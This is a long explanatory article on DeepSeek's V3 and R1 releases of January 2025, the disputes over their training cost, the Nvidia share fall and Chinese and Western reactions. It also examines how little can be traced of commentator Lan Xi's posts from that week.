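# Lan Xi (阑夕) on DeepSeek and the global reaction of January 2025

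## Who Lan Xi is and what happened between December 2024 and January 2025

Lan Xi (阑夕) is the pen name of a Chinese technology commentator whose work appears on Weibo, WeChat and Chinese business news sites. Weibo is a public microblogging site where people repost one another's entries with their own comments. WeChat is a messaging app whose "public accounts" let writers send articles to subscribers. In January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released a model called R1, which came close to the best American systems at a small fraction of their price. A week later DeepSeek's app topped the US App Store, and US technology shares fell steeply.

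A search in Chinese for 阑夕 turns up one signed essay, from March 2026, and nothing on DeepSeek from January 2025: no original post, no copy on another site under Lan Xi's byline, and no press quotation that gives the name. This is weak evidence that Lan Xi kept quiet, because outside search engines reach only part of what people publish on Weibo and WeChat, and both users and platforms delete posts. It would also be odd for a Chinese technology commentator to ignore the largest Chinese technology story in years. Lan Xi probably did post about DeepSeek, but the content is unknown, so no opinion from January 2025 about the company's costs, its founder or the market can be attributed to Lan Xi unless a post turns up.

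### DeepSeek, High-Flyer and Liang Wenfeng

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng (梁文锋), a Zhejiang University graduate, first built High-Flyer (幻方), a quantitative fund, which trades on the output of statistical models. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, a survey of Chinese reactions for the newsletter ChinaTalk, date the fund to 2015, following the Shanghai news site The Paper. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Liang Wenfeng*, Liang and two engineering classmates set up the High-Flyer partnership in February 2016. Both dates may be right if the business started before it was legally formed as a partnership.

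By 2019 the fund managed more than 10 billion yuan, and that year Liang started a separate unit, High-Flyer AI, to research algorithms. Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai magazine, reports that the total passed 100 billion yuan for a time in August 2021 and that the industry counted High-Flyer among the "four heavenly kings" of Chinese quantitative investing. So Liang had money and several years of practice with machine learning before the rush to build chatbots began.

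In May 2023 High-Flyer gave the name DeepSeek to a new, independent organisation for building large models. Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023) reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that its stated aim was to build human-level AI, and that copying ChatGPT was only part of the work. The company dates from July 2023. As of January 2025 it had taken no outside money, unlike nearly all its rivals. It has since done so, and in October 2026 TMTPost's *当DeepSeek成为一种亚文化* ("When DeepSeek becomes a subculture") referred to a newly completed financing round of 100 billion yuan.

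According to Schneider and colleagues, DeepSeek looked for people born around 1998 with no more than five years' work experience, much as other Chinese AI labs did. Its founder, Liang, kept a low profile and gave two long interviews, both to the business outlet 36Kr. In the first, he stressed openness and innovation without quick profit. By the second, his emphasis had shifted to proving to other Chinese engineers that a domestic team could do "hardcore innovation". Journalists around the world had little else to quote when they went looking for him in January 2025. Lazarus (2025), in the Fortune profile *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek*, wrote that the 40-year-old Liang had been relatively unknown until the week before.

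### From V3 to the share fall

Many accounts have DeepSeek appearing from nowhere. It had in fact been releasing models for a year. A second article in Xinmin Weekly (2025) lists them: DeepSeek LLM on 5 January 2024, V2 in May, V2.5 on 5 September, and VL2, a model that handles images as well as text, on 13 December. V2 was cheap enough to start a price war among Chinese AI companies. Even so, Schneider and colleagues write that China's AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024. The magazine's explanation is that dozens of Chinese companies were then bringing out models at once, and the big ones took the attention. The weeks that followed went like this:

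- **26 December 2024.** In the evening DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, with open weights: anyone could download the model's parameters and run it. The accompanying report gave a training cost of about 5.58 million dollars, a figure that leaves out earlier research.
- **20 January 2025.** DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. On the same day Liang was among the experts and business people whom Premier Li Qiang had invited to comment on the draft of the government's annual work report.
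- **26 and 27 January.** DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's charts. *DeepSeek霸屏 谁是“大赢家”？* (2025) ("DeepSeek fills every screen: who is the big winner?"), a Chinese newspaper feature, has it first among free apps in both the US and the Chinese store on 27 January, ahead of ChatGPT. By 29 January it also led in Australia, Canada, Singapore and the UK.
- **27 January.** US technology shares dropped, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost more than a sixth of its market value in a day.

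The Chinese-language service of the German broadcaster DW (2025) pointed out that R1 arrived just as Washington was tightening its export controls, which limit the AI chips and technology that American companies may sell to China. That timing gave the story a political side from its first week.

Attention inside China rose much more after R1 than after V3. The WeChat Index, Tencent's measure of interest in a term inside its app, gives a rough sense of the scale. According to *DeepSeek完全实用手册* (2025), a user's handbook from the Chinese technology publisher 至顶科技, the index for "DeepSeek" rose sixteenfold in five weeks, from about 60 million on 28 December, two days after V3, to 980 million on 31 January. The audience for writing about DeepSeek grew from a small and fairly expert group in late December to most of the Chinese internet by the end of January. An undated quotation about DeepSeek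 is therefore hard to interpret, because scepticism or enthusiasm meant something different before and after R1.

The company itself said little in those days, and other people did the explaining. Lunar New Year fell on 29 January. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an essay for Stanford's Global Digital Policy Incubator, Charles Mok describes a deserted headquarters in Hangzhou while the rest of the world argued about the models.

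Some of these explanations were unreliable. On 26 January, TechNode's *Silicon Valley stunned as China’s DeepSeek R1 surpasses US AI giants* (2025) traced the American alarm to V3, which it said had outperformed Meta's Llama 4 on benchmarks. Meta did not release Llama 4 until April, so nobody outside the company could have run that comparison, and the claim must have started as a leak or rumour. TechNode also rated R1 as equal to GPT-4, whereas Mok matches R1 with o1, OpenAI's much stronger reasoning model, and V3 with GPT-4o.

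### How a Weibo post or a WeChat article reaches other readers

Chinese commentary from that week reached foreign readers by several routes, and they differ in how well they preserve the author's name and words.

A repost within Weibo is the most reliable kind of copy while the original entry exists, because it shows the entry below the new comment with its author's name and a link back. If the author deletes the entry, it disappears from every repost and only the comments remain. People who expect a deletion therefore take screenshots. These remain after the original is deleted, but they have no working link, and anyone can crop or fake them. Text copied and pasted into a new post is even less reliable because the author's name is often left out.

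WeChat articles are more reliable records. Each has its own address, title and date, and an author can mark a piece as original, which stops other accounts from reprinting it in full without permission. Business news sites that take outside contributors are about as good. The TMTPost article on DeepSeek as a subculture, for example, gives the contributor's pen name (山农下山) with a link to a profile, the time of publication to the minute, and the province the contributor was posting from. Where a Lan Xi article survives in this form, there is little doubt about who wrote it or when.

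ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, ran an English version of APPSO's *DeepSeek tops the App Store* (2025) and credited the Chinese outlet as author. The page, timestamped 18:47 on 26 January, is the reason to think that DeepSeek's app had reached first place in at least one country's store a day before the date given in the newspaper feature. The English version is good evidence that APPSO published the article, but much weaker evidence that APPSO chose a particular phrase, because translation can change the wording.

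The same problem affects remarks first made in English. DW's report quotes Alexandr Wang, the head of the American company Scale AI, telling CNBC that DeepSeek's model was level with the best American ones. Wang spoke in English, but DW printed his remark in Chinese. A writer who found it on Weibo and translated it back into English would be quoting a sentence that Wang never spoke.

On 26 January 2025 Li Guangmi, the founder of the investment firm Shixiang (拾象), gathered dozens of AI researchers, investors and engineers for a closed discussion of DeepSeek. A summary was posted on WeChat. Two days later Schneider and colleagues published an English translation on ChinaTalk, with links to the Chinese text and an archived copy, but they used machine translation for a long technical section, points 18 to 48. A translator using the name Cosmia Nebula found that section behind ChinaTalk's paywall,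 retranslated it, copied the rest from ChinaTalk and posted the full text on a free hosting site as Shixiang's *A High Level Closed-Door Session Discussing DeepSeek* (2025). Nebula explains in a note at the top that the text combines the work of two sets of translators, but a reader who sees only one paragraph on social media will not see the note.

Even the Chinese summary doesn't identify who said what. For instance, it includes the claim that China trailed the United States by three to nine months, where outsiders had assumed two years. The speaker may have been a researcher with inside knowledge or an investor with a position to defend. Shixiang takes responsibility for the summary as a whole, but the estimate has no named source.

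Sources also link DeepSeek's nickname, "the Pinduoduo of AI" (after a discount shopping platform), to different periods. Xinmin Weekly links it to the launch of V2 in May 2024, while the newspaper feature of February 2025 links it to DeepSeek's prices after R1. Someone who found the phrase in an undated post could place it in either period, eight months apart.

The English-language press attributed Weibo posts worst of all. Schneider and colleagues quote a viral post whose writer had never expected to "shed tears for AI", and they credit it only to "a user". The Chinese figures they name in their survey of reactions are executives: Feng Ji, whose studio made the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, and Zhou Hongyi of the security company Qihoo 360. Bloomberg's *Chinese Cheer DeepSeek as Tech Victory in Face of US Curbs* (2025) credits a viral text to Weibo users "including Hu", but the text was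 an answer from DeepSeek's own model, which listed six causes for Nvidia's fall and denied that DeepSeek had anything to do with it. If it had been copied twice more, it could easily have been presented as a Chinese commentator's opinion of the crash. Some of the unsigned Weibo lines in that week's coverage might be Lan Xi's, but a reader can't tell from the lines which ones, if any, are.

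## V3, R1, Liang Wenfeng and the claims about cost

Lan Xi's view of V3, R1 and Liang is unknown, but others made many claims about them at the time, and DeepSeek's own papers settle several. The best-known claim is that DeepSeek trained its model for less than six million dollars. DeepSeek published that figure for V3, based on a short calculation.

### How DeepSeek arrived at 5.576 million dollars

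DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to satisfy US export controls. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) measures the work in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Pre-training, in which the model learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments), took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the length of text it could handle took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. This is equivalent to running all 2,048 chips for about 57 days.

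The dollar figure is therefore a notional rent, not a sum DeepSeek paid. Buying 2,048 chips at about $30,000 each, roughly the market price of an H100, would have cost about $61 million, excluding electricity and a building. The hours are more certain than the dollar figure because the price per hour is an assumption, and other people assume different prices.

In the same passage, DeepSeek's researchers write that the figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of training the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason during post-training.

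Commentators often left out these limits. A few days after V3 came out, the newsletter Geopolitechs, in an article about whether American companies' lead in computing power still mattered as much, compared the 5.58 million dollars with the tens of billions that some large AI projects require. But budgets of that size also cover staff, failed experiments, the computing that serves customers, and data centres that run for years. A single training run would be small by comparison at any company, including the American ones.

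Xinmin Weekly came closer to a fair comparison when it set V3's cost against 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But that figure seems to belong to the original GPT-4. Stanford's AI Index gave it as an estimate for that model in April 2024, a month before GPT-4o was released. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in 2022, on older chips, so some of the gap comes from two years of general progress.

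### Where the savings came from

Comparing GPU-hours avoids most of these problems. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024, which performed about as well or slightly worse. Training Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as V3, on chips with faster links between them. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, puts the figure for Apertus-70B, a Swiss public model, at about 6 million. All three models were trained on roughly the same amount of text.

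| Model | Parameters used per token | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per billion parameters used |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 2.788 million (H800) | 75,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 30.84 million (H100) | 76,000 |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | about 6 million (H200) | 86,000 |

The last column hardly varies. V3 was cheaper than Llama almost entirely because it used fewer parameters at a time.

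V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses a design called "mixture of experts". In most of its layers, DeepSeek's engineers divided the part that holds most of the parameters into 256 small networks, called experts, plus one more that processes every token. For each token, a router scores the 256 experts and selects the eight with the highest scores. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion parameters, about 5.5% of the total, for each token. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the cost of training depends on those 37 billion parameters, not all 671 billion. The model can still store far more than a 37-billion-parameter model could.

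In a mixture-of-experts model, the router often comes to choose the same few experts. The others get little training, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Most developers add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, the system lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty as a backstop.

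DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory, and the chip can multiply up to twice as many per second. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values, so rounding error is a risk. To limit it, DeepSeek's engineers gave each small block of numbers its own scale and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. When they trained smaller models with both the 8-bit method and 16-bit numbers, the error that training tries to reduce differed by less than 0.25%.

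The H800's slow links created another problem, because tokens have to travel between machines to reach their experts. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that keeps the chips calculating while the data moves. Judging by the table, V3's training got about as much useful work out of each chip-hour as Llama's did. This suggests the 8-bit arithmetic and the scheduling mostly made up for the slow links and the overhead of routing, rather than adding a second large saving.

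Multi-head latent attention, another of DeepSeek's techniques, mainly saves money when people use the model, though it gets much of the credit for the low training cost. As a model writes, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. This memory grows with the length of the text and limits how many users one chip can serve. V3 instead stores a compressed summary from which it can rebuild the keys and values, plus a short record of position. This takes 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 32,768 for the standard design with the same dimensions.

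This technique, unlike the 57-day training run, helps to explain DeepSeek's prices. V2 already used it in May 2024, along with the mixture of experts. DeepSeek charged one yuan per million tokens for V2, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and still made a profit.

The main ideas were thus public more than seven months before the share fall. Mohanty's *The DeepSeek Series* (2025) follows them through the papers DeepSeek published over the preceding year, and groups much of the work under saving memory and fitting the software to limited hardware. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) likewise finds many small gains, combined with shrewd chip buying and in-house skill, rather than a single breakthrough.

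### The dispute over chips and total spending

Some sceptics doubted that DeepSeek could have trained V3 in so few GPU-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tests this with general formulas for how much computing a model of a given size needs. The formulas predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, a tenth less than DeepSeek reported. (The predicted cost is only 2.9 million dollars because the formulas assume a lower price per GPU-hour.) The reported figure could still be false if DeepSeek trained on much more text than it disclosed. But it is about what an engineer would expect for the model DeepSeek described, and anyone can confirm the model's size by downloading it.

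The better objection is that the number, even if correct, leaves out the rest of DeepSeek's spending. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, made this case in *DeepSeek V3 and the Actual Cost of Training Frontier AI Models*, published in January 2025 before R1 came out. He guessed that experiments before the final run had used two to four times as much computing as the run itself, which at DeepSeek's rate would add between 11 and 22 million dollars. He estimated that running the whole laboratory cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

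At the end of that month, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis went further in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimating that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation and that the servers had cost about 1.6 billion dollars, nearly 290 times the published figure for V3. DeepSeek has not published accounts that would confirm or refute these estimates.

The figure of 50,000 also changed meaning as people repeated it. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, had given "50k Hopper GPUs" as his best guess in late 2024. The Hopper family includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20, and SemiAnalysis later counted about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with H20s making up much of the rest. ChinaTalk's article on what the headlines missed turned Patel's estimate into a reported cluster of 50,000 H800s. The difference between the chips matters legally as well as technically,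 because US rules barred the sale of H100s to China from 2022, while H800s stayed legal for another year.

Gregory Allen, a specialist in export controls, told the House science committee that Washington did not block the H800 until October 2023, and that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over the preceding twelve months exceeded 9 billion dollars. V3's cluster would have been well under 1% of that, so DeepSeek could easily have bought it legally. It is harder to establish whether the company also holds banned chips. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, DeepSeek denies using illegally imported chips, but nobody outside the company can verify this.

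None of this contradicts the published cost of $5.576 million. A company can own 50,000 chips and train one model on 2,048 of them for two months. But the large holdings weaken the popular conclusion that any small team could now do the same. ChinaTalk argues that DeepSeek may have become efficient only because it already had a lot of computing power, including Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Finding out which shortcuts work takes many trial runs, which the published cost excludes.

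DeepSeek also saved money by following other labs. Geopolitechs points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had to pay for many dead ends while looking for new abilities, whereas DeepSeek knew roughly what was achievable before it began. This is fair, but Meta had the same advantage. Llama 3.1 came after GPT-4, and training it still took eleven times as many GPU-hours as training V3.

DeepSeek's own chatbot summed up the dispute when a Chinese news outlet asked it to write a question for Liang as a journalist would. The question, which Xinmin Weekly printed, was whether the cost advantage was really "financial resource arbitrage", achieved by shrinking the model or by using cheap chips that High-Flyer had hoarded early. V3 is not a smaller model, since it has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, though it uses fewer at once. The hoarded chips don't explain the published figure either, because DeepSeek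 priced every GPU hour at two dollars regardless of what it had paid for the chips. They probably do explain how DeepSeek could afford its earlier research.

### What R1 added to the bill

In January 2025 many people mistakenly applied V3's cost to R1. A WeChat article circulating at the time, translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek, computing, and a victory for open-source over closed-source* without the writer's name, explained that the 5.5 million dollars was for V3 and was only a fraction of V3's actual cost. The writer added that R1 must have cost more to train than V3, though DeepSeek had not yet published a figure for R1.

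It did so in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek had started from V3's pre-trained base and added reinforcement learning, a method in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to better answers. As *DeepSeek‑R1* (2025) explains, the model could learn to reflect and check its work in this way without human-written examples of reasoning. The cost has three parts:

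- **R1-Zero**, an experimental version trained by reinforcement learning alone, took 101,000 GPU-hours.
- **Example data** for the next stage took 5,000.
- **R1 itself** took 41,000.

At two dollars an hour, the 147,000 GPU-hours cost 294,000 dollars. Another Chinese company has reported a cost of the same order of magnitude. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 258,048 H800 hours, or 530,000 dollars, for the reinforcement learning stage of MiniMax-M1.

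So the WeChat writer was wrong about the added training, which cost about a twentieth as much as V3. The claim holds only if R1's cost includes the V3 base, which brings the total to about 5.87 million dollars. The people who wrote that R1 had cost "under six million" happened to be close to this total. But it leaves out the same kinds of costs as the V3 figure. DeepSeek disclosed alongside the *Nature* paper that it had also used A100s for preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which the 294,000 dollars for the added training does not cover.

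The same WeChat writer made a better prediction about how cheaper training would affect spending. According to Geopolitechs, the writer argued that laboratories do not cut their budgets when training becomes more efficient, but use the same computing power to build stronger models. The writer's example was DeepSeek, which was still short of chips despite its early stockpile and careful engineering.

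### What Liang had said about money and chips

Liang had talked about all this before V3 existed, in his two interviews with Waves (暗涌), a 36Kr publication. The first appeared in May 2023. The second came out in Chinese in July 2024, and some English accounts date it to November because ChinaTalk published its translation then.

Much of the writing about Liang in early 2025 presented an idealist who did not care about profit. The 2023 interview partly supports this. Asked about the expense of large models, Liang replied that there might be no commercial reason for open-ended research, because basic research has such a low return. In Xinmin Weekly's account, Liang compared doing such research to a family buying a piano because they can afford one and people at home are eager to play. The comparison depends on the family having money, and High-Flyer had a lot of it.

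Liang told Yu that the chip collection grew from a single card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000, mostly out of curiosity about what the machines could do. His account is less dramatic than another common story, that he had foreseen the AI boom and hoarded chips for it. High-Flyer did buy hardware early. The Jamestown Foundation cites a 2020 interview in which the fund's chief executive, Lu Zhengzhe, said it had already put 100 million yuan into hardware alone.

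In the second interview, Liang said that V2 had surprised American engineers because a Chinese company had joined their contest as an innovator rather than a follower. He thought the real gap between China and the United States was more in originality than in time. He was modest about efficiency, estimating that the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to reach the same result. He attributed half of this gap to model design and training and half to data. V3 appeared five months later and used one-eleventh as many GPU-hours as Meta's Llama. Both figures can be right, since Liang was comparing China with the best laboratories abroad, and Meta was probably not the most efficient of them.

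In the same interview Liang said "Money has never been the problem for us", and named the American ban on advanced chips as the real obstacle. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes the remark and uses V3 as evidence that export controls cannot fully stop a country from building near-frontier models. Liang's complaint is also evidence that the controls were hurting DeepSeek. V3's engineering fits both readings, because DeepSeek worked hard to get around the slow links the controls had imposed.

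Xinmin Weekly also quotes Liang's motto of doing things alone without relying on capital, a approach DeepSeek has since given up. Zhang Jingwei (张经纬, 2026), in *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* ("Liang Wenfeng comes down the mountain: what is DeepSeek looking for?"), cites foreign press reports that Tencent and the battery maker CATL led DeepSeek's financing, which had reached 105.5 billion yuan by November 2026.

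## The US market fall, Western commentary and the spread of Lan Xi's posts

On Monday 27 January 2025 Nvidia's share price fell 16.86%, from $142.62 to $118.58. Luo Yunmei (羅昀玫), writing for the Taiwanese financial site Anue, put the loss in market value at $589 billion, more than twice Nvidia's previous one-day record of about $279 billion. Xinmin Weekly gives $592.7 billion, probably because it used a slightly higher share count. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 3.1%. The Dow Jones index closed 0.7% higher, although *What do Chinese netizens say about DeepSeek, the “ChatGPT killer” AI?*, published by Dao Insights, reports that it tumbled too. Most of the selling was in companies tied to AI.

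The news behind the fall was already public. The cost figure for V3 had been out for a month and R1 for a week, but more people were now paying attention. Nvidia had slipped about 3% on the Friday, and a "sky is falling" mood took over social media that weekend, according to a news article reposted as Kowatek's *DeepSeek panic triggers tech stock sell-off as Chinese AI tops App Store*.

Investors broadly reasoned that DeepSeek had come close to the best American models with about 2,000 second-rate chips. If other companies could do the same, they would not need all the chips they planned to order, and Nvidia's profits would grow more slowly. A share price reflects many years of expected profits, so even a modest cut in expected growth removes a lot of value. The $589 billion fall in Nvidia's market value was about four and a half times its sales over the previous year. Luo quotes Tiger Research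 analysts, who told clients that the key question was whether capital spending would keep growing in 2026.

Other share prices indicate that investors feared a smaller market for computing as a whole. If they had expected customers to switch to cheaper suppliers, Nvidia's rival AMD should have gained, but it fell more than 6%. Broadcom, which helps companies such as Google design their own chips, fell 17%, and electricity suppliers also fell.

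Xinmin Weekly took the market's fall as confirmation of how disruptive DeepSeek's efficiency was. The fall is good evidence of what investors expected, but it doesn't confirm that they were right.

### Whether cheaper AI means fewer chips

The main objection is that cheaper AI may raise total demand for chips. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Whether it happens depends on how much more AI people use when the price falls. If each task needs a tenth of the computing it did before, demand for chips halves when people run five times as many tasks and doubles when they run twenty times as many.

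The unnamed WeChat writer whom Geopolitechs translated expected growth, mostly from inference, the computing a model does to answer people. The writer pointed out that American cloud companies were still competing for electricity and had locked in supplies through 2030. The writer also argued that cheaper training would not leave their data centres idle, because the companies had built most of them for their own businesses and for inference.

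Nvidia made a similar argument in response to the fall. According to Laoyaoba, a Chinese semiconductor news site, a spokesperson said that inference needs large numbers of Nvidia's chips and fast networks. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, but the point was sound, because R1's written reasoning uses more computing per question than a direct answer would. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein, whom Luo also quotes, called the market's reaction exaggerated. They were willing to accept that DeepSeek had cut costs tenfold, but said that each new generation of models costs more.

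Early evidence favoured the objectors. By 31 January, *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had reported that H100 prices were soaring, which would be unlikely if demand had collapsed. In February CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that Nvidia's share price had mostly recovered. ThePrint's *DeepSeek is the dawn of a new world order, say the Chinese* reported that Liu Dian of Fudan University had cited shifts in the capital market as a sign of a new world order, but those shifts had largely reversed within weeks.

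Nvidia's revenue was 39.3 billion dollars in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the fall. Three quarters later it was 57 billion, and it has kept growing since. Anyone who sold because they expected Nvidia's sales to shrink was wrong. It is harder to say that cheap models caused the growth. Three days before the fall, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced 60 to 65 billion dollars of capital spending for 2025, so Nvidia's revenue might have risen as much without DeepSeek.

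The WeChat writer also described a threat to Nvidia from rival chipmakers. V3's design does not depend on specially written low-level code, so engineers can adapt it fairly easily to other makers' chips, and AMD had just announced support for it. Total demand for chips could therefore rise while Nvidia's share of it fell. The revenue figures show that Nvidia kept growing despite any such loss.

### What Chinese readers heard from the West

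Weibo users followed the American reaction closely. McCarthy's CNN report *China celebrates DeepSeek’s breakout AI success as tech race heats up* lists "DeepSeek overturns the US stocks overnight" and "DeepSeek makes Meta panic" among the trending hashtags. Lan Xi's opinion of the Meta story, or of any other Western interpretation that reached China that week, is unknown.

The Meta story began with an anonymous post on Blind, a site where employees discuss their companies. The post was online by 23 January, when usonian (2025) linked to it on a forum in *Meta genai org in panic mode*. The anonymous writer, apparently a Meta employee, said that V3 had already outperformed the unreleased Llama 4 in benchmarks, that engineers were frantically dissecting DeepSeek's work, and that managers were worried about justifying their budget. The writer added that dozens of "leaders" in Meta's generative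 AI group each earned more than V3 had cost to train.

TechNode almost certainly got its odd line about Llama 4 from this post, as it repeated the claim as fact in nearly the same words three days later. The salary comparison is vivid but misleading, because it sets a manager's pay against the notional rent for one training run.

Fortune's *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) gave the story more weight, describing four groups of Meta engineers assigned to respond to DeepSeek. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, played this down on 3 February. Chen Youjia (陳又嘉) of Anue reports that Bosworth had an email from six months earlier predicting such a model, though not which company would build it, and that Meta had been watching DeepSeek for a month before it became big news.

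Both accounts could be true. A company can assign engineers to study a competitor without panicking, and Bosworth had good reason to sound calm. But in hindsight the post seems more credible than most anonymous leaks, because Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it came out in April 2025 and Meta reorganised its AI work that summer. Investors did not think DeepSeek was bad for Meta. Meta's shares rose nearly 2% on the day Nvidia's fell sharply, presumably because Meta buys chips and would gain from needing fewer.

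The most quoted phrase came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*). He was referring to the Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite in October 1957, which shocked Americans. Malik (2025) replied in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* that the analogy revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek.

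Malik is mostly right. Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, whereas R1 caught up with a type of model that OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. Soviet engineers also worked in secret, but DeepSeek published its methods, so American laboratories could start using them at once. The analogy doesn't fit the share fall either. Washington responded to Sputnik by founding NASA and spending heavily on science, and a similar response to DeepSeek would have meant American companies buying more chips.

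*What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes a slower shock, which would be much harder to see in a day's share prices. Chinese companies might put cheap models to use across factories, cities and offices until American policymakers realised they had misjudged where AI's value lay.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the national framing. In a LinkedIn post that the Kowatek article reproduces, he wrote that the correct reading was "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones", and that DeepSeek had built on open work, including Meta's software and Llama models. He was right about DeepSeek's use of open work, but "surpassing" was too strong, because R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 and the best closed models have stayed ahead since. His reading also served Meta's interests, since Meta gave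 its models away.

The WeChat writer agreed with LeCun about who was losing, arguing that customers would have almost no reason to pay for access to a closed model that could not match R1. This argument is stronger than LeCun's because open models can force prices down if they are good enough for most of the work, even if they are not the best.

Doubts about the export controls pleased Chinese commentators most. Luo wrote that Chinese AI had found a way around the bans by using limited resources well. Baptista and Diviggiano of Reuters quote a military commentator, Chen Xi, as saying that American containment had "completely failed".

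V3 is poor evidence for that, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which were still legal to export under the early, loose version of the rules. Judging the later version would require knowing how much computing power Chinese laboratories could get for the models that came after V3. Eleanor Olcott and colleagues at the Financial Times warned that American companies were building very large clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which might widen the gap again. Huanqiu, the website of the Communist Party tabloid Global Times, published their article in translation.

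### Tracing the posts

No translation or criticism of any January post by Lan Xi has been found, nor has a dated repost count that would support calling one "widely shared".

The available figures measure interest in DeepSeek generally, not the reach of Lan Xi's posts. Dao Insights gives 110 million views for the hashtag "DeepSeek" and 41.87 million for one about its founder going home to Guangdong for the New Year. Each total covers everyone who used the hashtag, however few readers they had. The New York Times' *Inside China, DeepSeek Provides a National Mic Drop Moment* reports that four of Weibo's ten most popular topics on the Monday evening concerned DeepSeek. A technology commentator who posted that day would have had a huge potential audience but also a lot of competition.

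Chen Xi, whom Reuters quoted, is not Lan Xi, though someone skimming English coverage could easily confuse the two. Widely shared statements can also be misattributed. On New Year's Eve, a modest statement under Liang Wenfeng's name spread across the Chinese internet, describing DeepSeek's work as adding a few screws to the edifice of Chinese language models. Afra explains in *DeepSeek and Destiny* that the statement was fake and that Liang had stayed silent. Many people believed it, perhaps because they hoped he would say it.

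Even remarks whose authorship is certain changed in translation. Feng Ji, the video game producer, wrote on Weibo that DeepSeek *may* (可能) be an achievement on the scale of the nation's destiny. The Bloomberg report that Gulf News reprinted as *Chinese citizens hail DeepSeek’s feat, gloat about US chip curbs* keeps the "may". Schneider and colleagues and Afra both omit it, so Feng's hopeful guess reads as a declaration.

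Chinese reports of American news also contained mistakes. Zuckerberg had written that Meta planned to invest 60 to 65 billion dollars in 2025. Huanqiu mistranslated this as a plan to *increase* investment by that amount, which would have brought the total to around 100 billion. Laoyaoba reported that President Trump had overturned Biden's new restrictions on chip exports, but Trump had revoked an earlier order on AI safety, and the chip rule stayed in place until May. A Chinese commentator who relied on translated news that week could therefore have reached wrong conclusions despite reasoning carefully.

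### Three other Chinese responses

Three other responses from late January show how much Chinese opinion varied.

Hu Xijin, a retired editor-in-chief of Global Times, drew a lesson about sanctions from DeepSeek. The New York Times quotes him as writing that a country with China's technological resources "cannot truly be suppressed", and that American chip policy might backfire. He has a point, since the H800's slow links did push DeepSeek's engineers into some of their best work. But Hu also suggested that sanctions in one area could lead to Chinese breakthroughs that outpace the United States. R1 does not show that, because it matched an American model that was already public.

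The publicity department of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, published a short commentary on the company. Pekingnology's *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek* translates its title as "DeepSeek Leaps onto the Scene". The commentary is usually dated 28 January, though Reuters gives the 29th. It opens by citing the app's place in the Chinese and American charts, foreign media reports of a shaken Silicon Valley, and experts who rated the model level with ChatGPT. Foreign reporters then quoted the commentary as a sign of Chinese pride, though that pride was partly a response to earlier foreign coverage. Reuters reports more than 100,000 reads, but WeChat's public counter stops at 100,000, so the true number could be much higher.

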